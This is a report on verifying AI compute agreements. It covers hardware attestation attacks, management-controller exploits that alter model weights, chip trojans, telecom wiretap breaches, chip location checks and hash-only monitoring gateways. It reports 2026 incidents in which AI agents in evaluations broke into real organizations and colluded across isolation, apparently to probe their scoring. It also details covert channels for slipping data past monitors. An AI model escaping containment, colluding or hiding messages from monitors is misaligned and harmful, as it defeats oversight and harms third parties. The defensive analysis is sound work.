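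### How much the experiments say about real data centers

These attacks show that a guarantee can fail even on a fully updated machine and against an attacker with little money. They don't measure how often it would fail in a guarded facility, because the researchers could work on their servers for as long as they liked and were unlikely to be stopped by a guard or colleague. There is no comparable set of trials against the staff and procedures of a working data center.

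The laboratory results probably overstate the danger of theft by an outsider or an inspector. An inspector under continuous escort would find it hard to open a server and attach a device. A maintenance technician has a much better chance, and KU Leuven names such staff as possible attackers. The two-person rule in the draft SL5 standard would make the attack difficult for a technician too, unless both people were involved.

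Laboratory attacks are much more realistic when the prover forges attestations, because it owns the servers, chooses when to work on them and employs the guards. It can also practice on spare machines until the attack works reliably. If the prover is a determined state, the verifier should assume that attestation from an ordinary server processor adds little to the chance of detection, unless seals or cameras show that nobody has tampered with the server.

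Attestation could still be a useful check on a commercial prover. A company might save some money by forging reports to its regulator, but it would risk prosecution and its technicians would have to keep the secret.

### Management controllers and data processing units

Attackers have exploited management controllers outside the laboratory. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, management software from the company AMI that many server makers use. An attacker with network access to the controller could bypass its login and take control of the server. AMI released a fix. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of exploited flaws. CISA's entry doesn't list the victims, so it doesn't show how often attackers have used the flaw against AI clusters.

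In October 2026 Eclypsium demonstrated that an attacker could change an AI model's behavior through the hardware it ran on, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The experiment used an Nvidia computing platform. The attacker needed network access to either a management controller or a data processing unit, a separate chip that handles tasks such as networking for the server. Certain security settings had to be off. The attack took less than a minute.

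Eclypsium altered the model's weights in memory while the model was in use. In one test, the model then gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. The user would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Nvidia replied that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how the operator configures and uses them. Two independent hardware security experts who reviewed the findings for CNN found them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as others that exploit a device's direct access to memory. The lack of novelty is not very reassuring, since attackers may already know the method.

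Attacks that require security protections to be off are easier for a prover, which can configure its own servers however it likes, than for an outside saboteur, who would have to find a badly configured server or change the settings without being noticed. A verifier that relies on these protections should therefore check that they are on, and check again after maintenance.

The experiment also exposes a gap in attestation. Even if the report made at startup covers the weights, it wouldn't show a change made to them an hour later, so a prover could load the model that passed a safety test and then alter it in memory. A verifier that later recomputed a sample of answers from the declared weights would have some chance of noticing the difference.

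An attacker with this access could also steal data, since a compromised data processing unit can both read and change the machine's memory. The prover therefore has reason to be careful about connecting verification equipment to the management network. A verifier that wants the controllers' readings doesn't need a connection that can also send them commands. HD Moore, a longtime cybersecurity researcher, disclosed several more flaws in management controllers in the summer of 2026, and CNN reported that the flaws offer a way into the systems Eclypsium attacked.

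### Changes hidden in the chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, whereas the attacks described so far start from a chip that matches its design. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker could insert a trojan without changing the chip's visible layout, by altering only the doping, the small amounts of other elements that give parts of the silicon their electrical properties. In one of their examples, a random number generator still passed standard tests but produced numbers that the attacker could guess, which would make keys generated from them easy to break.

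More recent work shows that even a change of components can be invisible. Chip designers assemble circuits from small ready-made parts called standard cells. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) examined electron microscope images of four chips from different generations of manufacturing technology. All four had cells that do different things but look the same from the back of the chip. Many were exact opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and an identical-looking one that reverses it.

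Dorschel and colleagues used such pairs to design a backdoor in Ibex, a small processor core, that gives an attacker unauthorized privileges. The attacker would need access to the design files at the factory or on their way there, which a single employee could have. They give no cost for the attack. The experiment used an anonymized public dataset rather than a commercial product, so no chipmaker had to reply.

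The oldest of the four chips used 90-nanometer technology and the newest 28-nanometer, which is far behind current AI chips. The problem was worst in the newest chip, so it may well be worse still in a modern GPU, but the study didn't test one. The result applies only to this type of image. Some microscope techniques can reveal differences in doping, though Dorschel and colleagues expect that covering a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult. They didn't examine whether electrical tests would expose the backdoor.

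The plan to let each side take apart a random selection of network taps is weaker if a malicious cell can look exactly like the correct one, because examining 100 devices under a microscope is then no better than examining one. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers avoid cells that can be confused with each other, which they say would have little effect on chip area or performance. The parties could require this for a new verification chip, but not for GPUs already in a data center.

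The survey by Ilhan and others (2026) covers a wider range of attacks and found no single check sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya and colleagues report that these attacks include malicious circuit blocks bought from another company, changes in doping, and the replacement of a whole piece of silicon inside its package. Checking the finished chip against its design files would miss a malicious block that was in the design from the start. Carefully reviewing the design would miss a change made at the factory, and neither would help if someone replaced the silicon after inspection.

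With several checks, an attacker would have to avoid detection at every stage, but the survey's conclusion about single checks doesn't show how much protection a combination would give.

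## Experience with outside access in phone networks, AI chips and model testing

Phone companies have experience that laboratory attacks can't provide of how an access system holds up after years in a working network, with ordinary staff and routine upgrades. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which is more than 30 years old, requires them to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen to a customer's calls. This is called lawful interception, and it resembles verification because a company has to build in access for an outside party. Intruders have gained that access and used it themselves at least twice.

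### The Athens wiretaps

From August 2004 until early 2005, someone tapped the mobile phones of about 100 customers of Vodafone Greece. They included the prime minister, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the case from parliamentary depositions, technical documents and interviews.

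Phone calls pass through switches, the computers that connect one phone to another. Vodafone's switches came from the Swedish company Ericsson, whose interception software had two parts. One part ran inside the switch, where it copied a tapped call and sent the copy to a police line. The other was a management program in which operators entered each court order. An auditor could compare the taps running in the switch with the orders in the management program to find any tap without an order.

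Vodafone hadn't bought the management program, but an upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying function anyway. The switches could now tap calls, and the company had no program for authorizing or logging taps. The intruders added the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of their own code, which started taps directly and sent the copies to other mobile phones. The code kept its list of tapped numbers in a hidden part of memory and concealed itself from the switches' technicians. A normal audit might therefore have missed the taps even if Vodafone had owned the management program.

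In January 2005, an update to the intruders' code stopped some text messages from being delivered. Ericsson investigated the failures and found the code in March. Vodafone removed it within days, which almost certainly alerted the intruders before the police could trace their phones. The switches had kept logs for only five days, because billing data needed the storage space. Vodafone later wiped other access logs during an upgrade and destroyed the visitor books on schedule. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, nobody had established who the intruders were, how they got in or whether an employee had helped them.

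The intruders used the interception function, but there is no evidence that they got in through it. They needed control of the switch's software before they could use the function. It then presumably saved them a lot of work, since it could already copy a live call without the callers noticing.

Encryption would have stopped them only if it had covered the whole call. Vodafone's network encrypted calls between a phone and the nearest base station, but not in the core, where the switches were. Prevelakis and Spinellis note that encrypting calls end to end would have made lawful taps very difficult too. Encryption in an AI cluster hinders network taps in the same way.

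In *A Malfeasant Design for Lawful Interception*, written when the scandal broke, Spinellis blamed the lack of compartmentalization in Ericsson's management program, but that program turned out not to be installed. The later investigation suggests two simpler precautions for a cluster. The owner should remove access functions it doesn't use, rather than leave them dormant, and it should use a separate computer, which the remaining functions can't alter, to record what they do.

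### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal revealed that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into phone companies in the United States and elsewhere. The FBI and CISA said in a joint statement that the hackers stole customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers also copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. According to Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025), they accessed at least nine US companies and the systems that handle such requests.

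In Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said the intruders had accessed the wiretap systems but had not necessarily first entered every company's network through them. At two of the victims, investigators found that the intruders had explored other parts of the network before reaching the wiretap system. US agencies and their foreign partners said the group often targeted features of Cisco network equipment.

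The hackers therefore targeted the wiretap systems, but at two companies they got in another way. The official's wording leaves open whether they got in through the wiretap systems elsewhere. Many of the breached systems kept too few logs to monitor what their devices were doing, so the full answer may never be known.

The stolen court-order data may have been especially valuable because CALEA systems also handle orders for surveillance of foreign agents. A foreign intelligence service that saw those orders could learn which of its people the United States was watching. A verification device could also hold the verifier's secrets, such as which days' logs the verifier plans to check. A prover that obtained this list could make sure the logs for those days showed no violations, and cheat on other days.

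After the Athens case, the security researcher Matt Blaze argued that interception interfaces become inviting targets, as Spinellis reported. Salt Typhoon supports his argument, but neither case is good evidence that the interfaces made break-ins more frequent. They clearly made break-ins more harmful. Suppose a cluster has a 10% chance of a serious intrusion, which would mean a loss of 100 units to its owner. If a network tap lets the intruder read traffic it couldn't have read before, the loss might rise to 150. The expected loss then rises from 10 to 15, even though the chance of an intrusion is the same.

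### The argument against built-in access

The best-known general case against such access is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), in which Abelson, Anderson and colleagues examined proposals to guarantee law enforcement access to all data and communications. Many of them had taken part in a 1997 study of the same question. They concluded that such a mandate would do even more damage in 2015 than it would have two decades earlier, because much more depended on an already insecure internet.

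Abelson and colleagues argued that guaranteed access would force developers to give up forward secrecy, the practice of encrypting messages with temporary keys and then discarding the keys. With forward secrecy, someone who breaks in today can't use a stolen key to read last year's messages. They also expected that adding an access requirement to millions of connected applications would create unanticipated flaws that would be hard to detect. Finally, they asked who would govern a worldwide access system, and how anyone would make it respect human rights and the rule of law.

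A defender of verification can reply that an interception system has to give the police the conversation itself, while a verifier may only need to confirm that a record is genuine. The gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would give the verifier hashes, which are like fingerprints of the data. Someone who broke into the verifier's office would find these instead of the data itself. IFP, a US think tank, claims more broadly that new hardware could prove statements about AI models without exposing sensitive information. It also says the hardware would need a research program of about three years and $30 million before industry could take it over.

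The reply is persuasive about what leaves the building, but less so about the device that computes the hashes, which has to read the data first. The intruders in Athens didn't need to intercept anything on its way to the police, because they had reprogrammed the machine that handled the calls. A hashing device could fail in the same way if an attacker could change its software and find another way to get the data out.

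Hashes also weaken one of the benefits of forward secrecy. If the verifier can ask in June about a log from March, the prover has to keep the log until June, including any customers' prompts it would otherwise have deleted. A short deadline for inspections would limit how much a thief could find.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The dispute over AI chips concerns much narrower access. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers bring them in through other countries. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a smuggled shipment can be a handful of GPUs or as many as 10,000. If chips could prove roughly where they were, the authorities would know which chips to look for.

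The leading method relies on servers at known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends a chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a built-in key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the bound

*D* = 200 × *T*

where *T* is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and *D* is the greatest possible distance in kilometers.

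Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the answer 6 milliseconds after sending the question. The signal took at most 3 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 600 kilometers. A cheater might use a radio or satellite link, which can be faster than fiber. To allow for this, the verifier can use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, which raises the bound to 900 kilometers. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so either bound rules it out.

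A cheater can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer than the bound allows. Answers can also be slow when nobody is cheating, because data can take an indirect route. In an IAPS example, data sent from Moscow to New York traveled 11,050 kilometers through several European cities, although the direct distance is about 7,500. With the stricter vacuum figure, IAPS expects that truthful owners would often fail to prove their chips were close enough, perhaps in more than half of cases. A slow answer should therefore prompt another measurement, preferably from a different landmark, before anyone accuses the owner.

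The result is also imprecise. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that even under the best conditions the method could hardly locate a chip more precisely than to within about 20 kilometers. That is enough to tell Singapore from China, but perhaps not to distinguish two data centers in the same region. GPS is more precise, but its signals often don't reach chips inside data centers, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200.

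Signal delay can't locate a chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet, because the chip doesn't respond. Inspectors can search a warehouse for such chips. CSET found signal delay more cost-effective than physical inspection, and recommended combining it with a small number of inspections.

IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of the chips.

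IAPS distinguishes the security needed against smugglers from what a treaty would require. A system that would probably catch them would deter many companies, but a state that doesn't mind being caught would be harder to stop. Such a state could also extract a chip's key and use it to answer location checks from somewhere else. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics rather than by a key, though they have tried this only in small tests.

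### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025. The original bill, published by the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, one of its sponsors, defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. It presented these mechanisms as a way to loosen other restrictions, because authorities that could detect smuggling could approve larger shipments to trusted countries more quickly.

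In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location verification. That month, industry groups objected that tracking would be burdensome and asked for a review of its technical feasibility first.

TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator also questioned Nvidia about whether such features could serve as backdoors for US access to secure systems. Nvidia said its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and that building them in would be a bad idea. According to Transformer, locating a chip by signal delay doesn't require either, and the bill didn't require them. But Chinese customers had no easy way to confirm Nvidia's denial.

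By December 2025 Nvidia had developed software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers. The software, which customers could choose to install, also monitored the health and inventory of their chips. Nvidia again ruled out a kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Will Now Let Data Center Customers Track Their Entire AI GPU*. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that the product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026. Because the software is optional, it can help an honest owner keep track of its chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

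On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. Accounts of what the bill requires differ. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), one supporter praised it for implementing location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported that it required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, and that existing security practices could count as compliance. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) supports the second account, since it lists location trackers as one possible mechanism alongside on-site audits and legal attestations. The office expected the law to cost the government $12 million through 2031, enough for ten full-time employees.

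An industry association to which Nvidia belongs opposed the bill that month, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) relays his account, including his remark that they never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't confirm it. Still, the company already offered free software that could tell customers which country their chips were in, so the basic method was evidently feasible, though this doesn't show whether it would work against someone trying to defeat it.

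The bill gained support that month amid reports about Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under US criminal investigation over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill already contained the Chip Security Act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

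Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December 4, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include the act in the final defense package. Congress still had to pass the package, so the act was not yet law. It would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Meanwhile, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional less than a year earlier, for its customers outside the United States that are neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The software can track the location of their processors for US government audits.

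### A location reply compared with an off switch

Much of the dispute comes from treating location tracking and remote disabling as one thing. Tracking is passive and disabling is active, so an attacker who took over the servers behind them could do very different things with each.

| | Location reply | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|
| What the outside party learns | Which chip answered, roughly where it is and that it is running | Possibly nothing |
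| What the outside party can do | Ask again or start an investigation | Slow or stop the chip |
| If its servers break down | Nobody can confirm locations for a while | Chips may stop, if they need regular permission to run |
| If an attacker controls its servers | The attacker could map the chips or make honest owners look suspicious | The attacker could stop many chips at once |
| If a hostile government controls its servers | It could use the map to plan espionage or an attack | It could use the chips as leverage in a crisis |

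The location map carries risks. It raises the military concerns that Harack and colleagues described, and a year of replies would show when a group of chips moved or stopped replying. But locations precise only to 20 kilometers leave out a good deal of detail, and a reply need not contain model weights, prompts or code.

The software that sends the reply may reveal more than a chip's location. Nvidia's software also reports on how the chips are performing, which could tell an observer how heavily a customer is using them. A customer should ask whether it can install an agent that reports only location, and who can update that agent, since a new version could add functions the customer never agreed to.

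Supporters' strongest argument for the act is that its requirements are modest compared with the problem. Chips are smuggled on a large scale, the Commerce Department has few people to investigate, and a location check shows investigators where to look. Modern GPUs can already prove their identity with a built-in key, so the check needs no new access to the data they process. Better enforcement might also let more countries buy chips with fewer restrictions.

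The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the act explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A company could still add one, and a later law could require it.

China's best argument is that a foreign customer has to consider what the mechanism may become, as well as what it does on the day of purchase. IAPS itself discussed "region locking", which would disable or limit a chip whose location nobody could verify. IFP's proposed hardware could change how a chip may be used depending on where it is. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have a license to operate and to verify that license before connecting. If the same American company makes the chip, signs its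 updates and answers to the US government, Beijing has reason to doubt that today's limits on the mechanism will last. Washington would have the same concern if American data centers ran on Chinese chips.

Nvidia's strongest objection is that overseas customers who distrust tracked chips might buy from Huawei instead, and the United States would lose both the sale and the ability to track those customers' chips. Huawei's chips were far behind in quality and quantity in 2025, so the immediate risk was probably small, but it would grow as they improved. The industry's claim that tracking may not work is now less convincing, given Nvidia's own tracking product.

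An agreement could address China's concern better than a national law can. The parties could publish the reply software, require that the chip have no disabling function, and let a neutral body run the landmarks. The ban on a disabling function matters because the company's switches in Athens contained a function it had never bought. If a disabling function were present but switched off, the customer would have to rely on everyone who could switch it on. Without a way to inspect the chip, however, the customer would have to take it partly on trust that the chip has no such function.

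### Outside testing of AI models in 2026

Outside access to AI developers has so far mostly meant testing. In 2026 several tests went wrong for reasons that had little to do with spying. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

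In a larger incident in July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier.

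In these incidents, the tests failed to contain the models, which reached systems that should have been out of reach. No thief or spy used an evaluator's access to enter a developer's cluster, so the incidents are not evidence that outside testing exposes model weights.

If a verifier runs a prover's model to check a claim about it, the evaluation environment has to keep the model in as well as keep intruders out. If the model escapes, the losses may fall on organizations that never agreed to the test, and someone else may notice before the prover or verifier does. Testing whether a model can write harmless text requires much less protection than testing whether it can attack computers, so the parties could limit the model's tools and network connections to those needed to check the particular claim.

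In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies as one of three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*).

An embedded evaluator would work more like a resident inspector than a tester who receives a finished model. The evaluator could check whether a test is isolated before it starts and might learn about an incident sooner, but would also have regular chances to overhear research plans or see how a new training method works. A developer could reduce this risk by limiting which teams and systems the evaluator can see, though every limit also gives the developer somewhere to hide a problem. The pledges are too recent to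 show how companies will set these limits, or whether they would accept evaluators who answer to a foreign government.

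## Design studies: monitoring devices that release only hashes

An evaluator who works inside an AI company will learn more than any single check requires. Two designs from 2026 aim to give the verifier evidence without letting anyone on its side read the prover's data. The first is the gateway described earlier, which Cankaya and colleagues call a Secure Gateway Device. It would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The second is Cankaya's wider system, described in a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. It adds an evaluation environment inside the prover's facility, where isolated computers would check samples of the data behind the hashes.

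If the prover must produce the exact data behind any hash the verifier picks, it must be ready to account for all the data that left the building.

Cankaya assumes a worst case in which one government and its companies work together to break the agreement, while another government and its companies try to steal model weights through the monitoring equipment. Both sides would still want to avoid getting caught, so the equipment only has to make cheating risky, not impossible.

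### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot in the example data center to summarize a contract. The request arrives encrypted, and a server at the edge of the facility decrypts it and passes it to the gateway in plain text. The prover's simplest way to cheat would be to use a different cable, so the verifier has to monitor the building and its wiring.

The gateway then cleans up the packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Each packet has a header with addressing information, some of which the sender can choose freely. For example, when the data center opens a connection, it can usually pick any of about 28,000 port numbers, enough to encode almost 15 bits. At 1,000 connections per second, a dishonest prover could smuggle out about 160 megabytes a day this way.

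A component called the active warden replaces these numbers with random ones and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program. Whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them, so the prover and verifier produce them together. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's. The combined number has a 1 in each position where the two differ, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. As long as one side chooses at random, the other can't control the result. Both sides watch the outgoing packets to check that the warden used the agreed numbers.

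The timing of packets could carry a message too, so the gateway releases them on a fixed schedule. In a 10-millisecond window, a fast link could carry up to 625,000 small packets, and the number sent could encode about 19 bits. The order of packets from different connections could encode far more. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore give each connection a fixed number of packets per window and let the warden set the order. The prover could still signal by opening and closing connections, but much more slowly.

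Next, a processor trusted by the verifier hashes the contents of a group of packets. The verifier could try to discover the text behind a hash by hashing likely candidates until one matched. If each hash covered a single token and nothing unpredictable, the verifier could read every answer using a table of about 200,000 hashes, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as specialized Bitcoin hardware could find any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together would solve the problem.

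The hash leaves through an optical fiber. A splitter divides the light, so the prover receives exactly what the verifier receives. The prover recomputes the hash from its own copy of the traffic and would notice if the verifier's processor had sent anything else. That processor might still hide a message in the timing of the hashes or in subtle changes to the light. To prevent this, the hashes pass through the prover's equipment, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back and controls when the hashes are sent on. But this would let the prover alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the final signal to the verifier's processor, which compares it with what it sent.

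The request continues to the GPUs, and the answer comes back through the same stages. The prover stores both texts and a manifest that matches each hash to its request.

Weeks later, the verifier picks one of these hashes at random and sends its choice into the evaluation environment through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The prover watches the fiber for any light going the wrong way.

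The prover then supplies the stored request and answer, the manifest entry and the technical settings needed to repeat the work. It can't substitute a more innocent text, because the hash wouldn't match. If it claims to have lost the data, it fails the challenge.

The prover could also supply the right data but lie about what it is. For example, it might have sent out the results of a forbidden experiment and labeled them as a contract summary. The evaluation environment therefore reruns the declared model on the request and compares the result with the answer the prover claimed. This requires fast AI chips, which neither side can fully trust. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer gives these chips the request but withholds the claimed answer, so a tampered chip can't copy it to fake a match.

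The evaluation environment also checks compliance with the agreement's rules, for example that the model is on an approved list. At least three sets of computers do all this separately, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result leaves the environment unless they agree. This stops the prover's computers from turning a failure into a pass and the verifier's computers from adding a stolen key to the result. By default, the result contains little more than the hash of the record that the verifier challenged, or of any data that broke the rules.

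### Why glass can replace trusted chips

Three decades of research on warhead inspections failed to produce electronics that both sides would trust. The two designs avoid this problem by letting each side rely on its own processors and check the other's through fiber splitters.

A common type of splitter is two glass fibers fused together so that light passes from one into the other. It has no memory, software or transistors, and inspectors can use a microscope to check it for tampering. Cankaya suggests making these splitters easy to swap, so that either side can remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

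A splitter shows everything a chip sends through the fiber, although it can't show whether the chip contains a backdoor. A malicious tap would still need a way to get the data out, so hidden changes to its circuit are less dangerous as long as the prover also prevents the tap from leaking data through radio signals or its power cable.

The tap's logic should be simple, and nobody should be able to reprogram it after installation. Both designs favor the FPGA, a chip whose circuit the buyer configures after manufacture, because a saboteur at the factory can't easily anticipate what that circuit will do. Cankaya wants the tap to read only the outer structure of each packet and never interpret its contents. A malicious prompt would then have no program to exploit, and intruders couldn't add their own code as they did to the phone switches in Athens.

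In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya limits the tap to capturing, timestamping, hashing, signing and forwarding traffic. With so few functions, it may be feasible to formally verify the tap, which means proving mathematically that its design does what its specification requires. The checking device in TrustGuard, an earlier research prototype that checks a processor's work before releasing the output, took only 3,543 lines of hardware description code. Galois' *High Voltage* outlines an attempt to use AI to verify about 1,200 lines of deployed code from WireGuard, an encrypted networking program, much faster than people could by hand. Operating systems and the software that runs AI chips contain far more code than either of these examples.

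A proof covers only what the specification includes. It might show that a circuit computes every hash correctly, but not that the factory built that circuit or that the finished chip emits no radio signal. A tap also needs a transceiver to turn light into bits. Cankaya notes that the transceiver contains a sophisticated signal processor, and that securing the supply chain for such processors takes years. This gives the prover another reason to watch everything the tap sends, even if the rest of the tap is simple.

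### What a random sample can prove

Rerunning every request would take about as much computing as the cluster itself, so the verifier checks a sample. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in 1,000 is false, each check has a 99.9% chance of missing the fraud. The chance that 3,200 checks all miss it is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching the prover.

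| Records checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,200 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for ten billion records as for ten million. However, the checks only limit the share of records that are false, so more work could be hidden in a larger fleet. If every record represents the same amount of computing, 0.1% of the work is that of 20 chips in the example data center and 10,000 chips in a national fleet of 10 million. The verifier would need 1.6 million checks to detect 20 chips' worth of hidden work in that fleet with the same confidence.

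The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record and never rejects a true one. If checks detected only half of the false records, 3,200 checks would catch the prover 80% of the time. At the earlier example's rate of one hardware error in 10,000 records, an honest prover would fail at least one of 3,200 checks in about 27% of audits. The parties should therefore agree in advance to rerun any failed record and draw a larger sample before making an accusation.

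Sampling can't reveal work that leaves no record. Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway to keep the results of secret work from getting out, not to prevent the work. A prover might run a forbidden experiment for weeks and need to send out only a few numbers, which it might be able to do by faking hardware failures. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 real failures a day. At that rate, faked failures that break off an answer at a chosen token could convey up to 13 bits each, or roughly 1,000 bits a day. The verifier would also need other evidence, such as an estimate of whether the chips had spare capacity.

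Messages hidden in ordinary answers are a larger gap. The earlier estimate of 40 megabits per second reflects the small deviations the check has to tolerate, because AI calculations can come out slightly differently when repeated. Cankaya argues that the calculations can be repeated exactly if the prover records the type of hardware, the model weights, the software versions, the division of work among chips and the number of requests processed together. So far, a proof of concept has done this for one small language model.

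Even if the verifier could repeat computations exactly, it would check only a sample of them. A token can carry at most about 17 bits. If a prover with 200,000 GPUs falsified 0.1% of its answers, it could send out about 7 megabits per second, enough to move a secretly trained one-terabyte model in two weeks. If the verifier made 3,200 checks on the records from those two weeks, the prover would have a 4% chance of escaping detection.

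### What the designs still expose

The prover could keep its internal traffic encrypted and let the gateway hash the encrypted version. The prover would then have to store the encryption keys so that the evaluation environment could decrypt the traffic later. A dishonest prover could hide messages in keys it chose itself, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating the keys jointly, like the random numbers in the headers. Hashing encrypted traffic seems the better choice for a prover that already encrypts its internal links, because the gateway never handles readable prompts.

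The prover has to keep the data behind every hash. For 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing traffic would take up at most 1,260 petabytes, and that the hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. Most of the volume is packaging around each token, which better formatting would remove. The greater problem, noted earlier, is that a thief could find prompts the prover would otherwise have deleted.

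Cankaya wants to be able to recheck old records with newer software, because a cheater can't know what future tests will look for. This is a good reason to keep records for a long time despite the risk of theft. As a compromise, the verifier could draw its sample every week, and the prover would then delete everything else. At 3,200 sampled records a week, the archive would grow by about 166,000 records a year instead of billions. But the verifier could no longer go back to records it hadn't chosen.

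In the evaluation environment, the verifier's computers work directly on model weights and customer data, so even a few leaked bits may matter. These computers could leak a bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, since the verifier would notice that no result came out. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such faults, beyond which they would raise suspicion. The limit should also account for which check fails. In a series of 3,200 checks, choosing which one to spoil could convey more than 11 bits, and one such fault in each monthly audit could leak a 256-bit key in less than two years. The prover could reduce this leak by releasing results only for whole batches, so that the verifier can't tell which check failed.

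The gateway is also in the path of the traffic, so if it stops working, the chatbot does too. The parties have to decide in advance whether traffic may bypass a broken gateway. If it may, the prover can break the gateway whenever it wants to send something unrecorded. If it may not, a saboteur can cut off every customer by disabling the gateway. Dividing the traffic among several gateways would limit the damage. Spares should be affordable, since Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of the network would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center. A passive tap would avoid most of this risk but couldn't remove hidden messages from headers or timing.

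The evaluation environment is probably the weakest part of the design. It has to run new test programs, handle secrets and accept data from both sides, and Cankaya acknowledges that this gives it a larger attack surface than the taps. But it might fit into three server racks, which the prover can guard much more strictly than a whole data center. The separate sets of computers can check each other only if they don't share a flaw, so they need different hardware, software and suppliers, yet still have to produce identical outputs.

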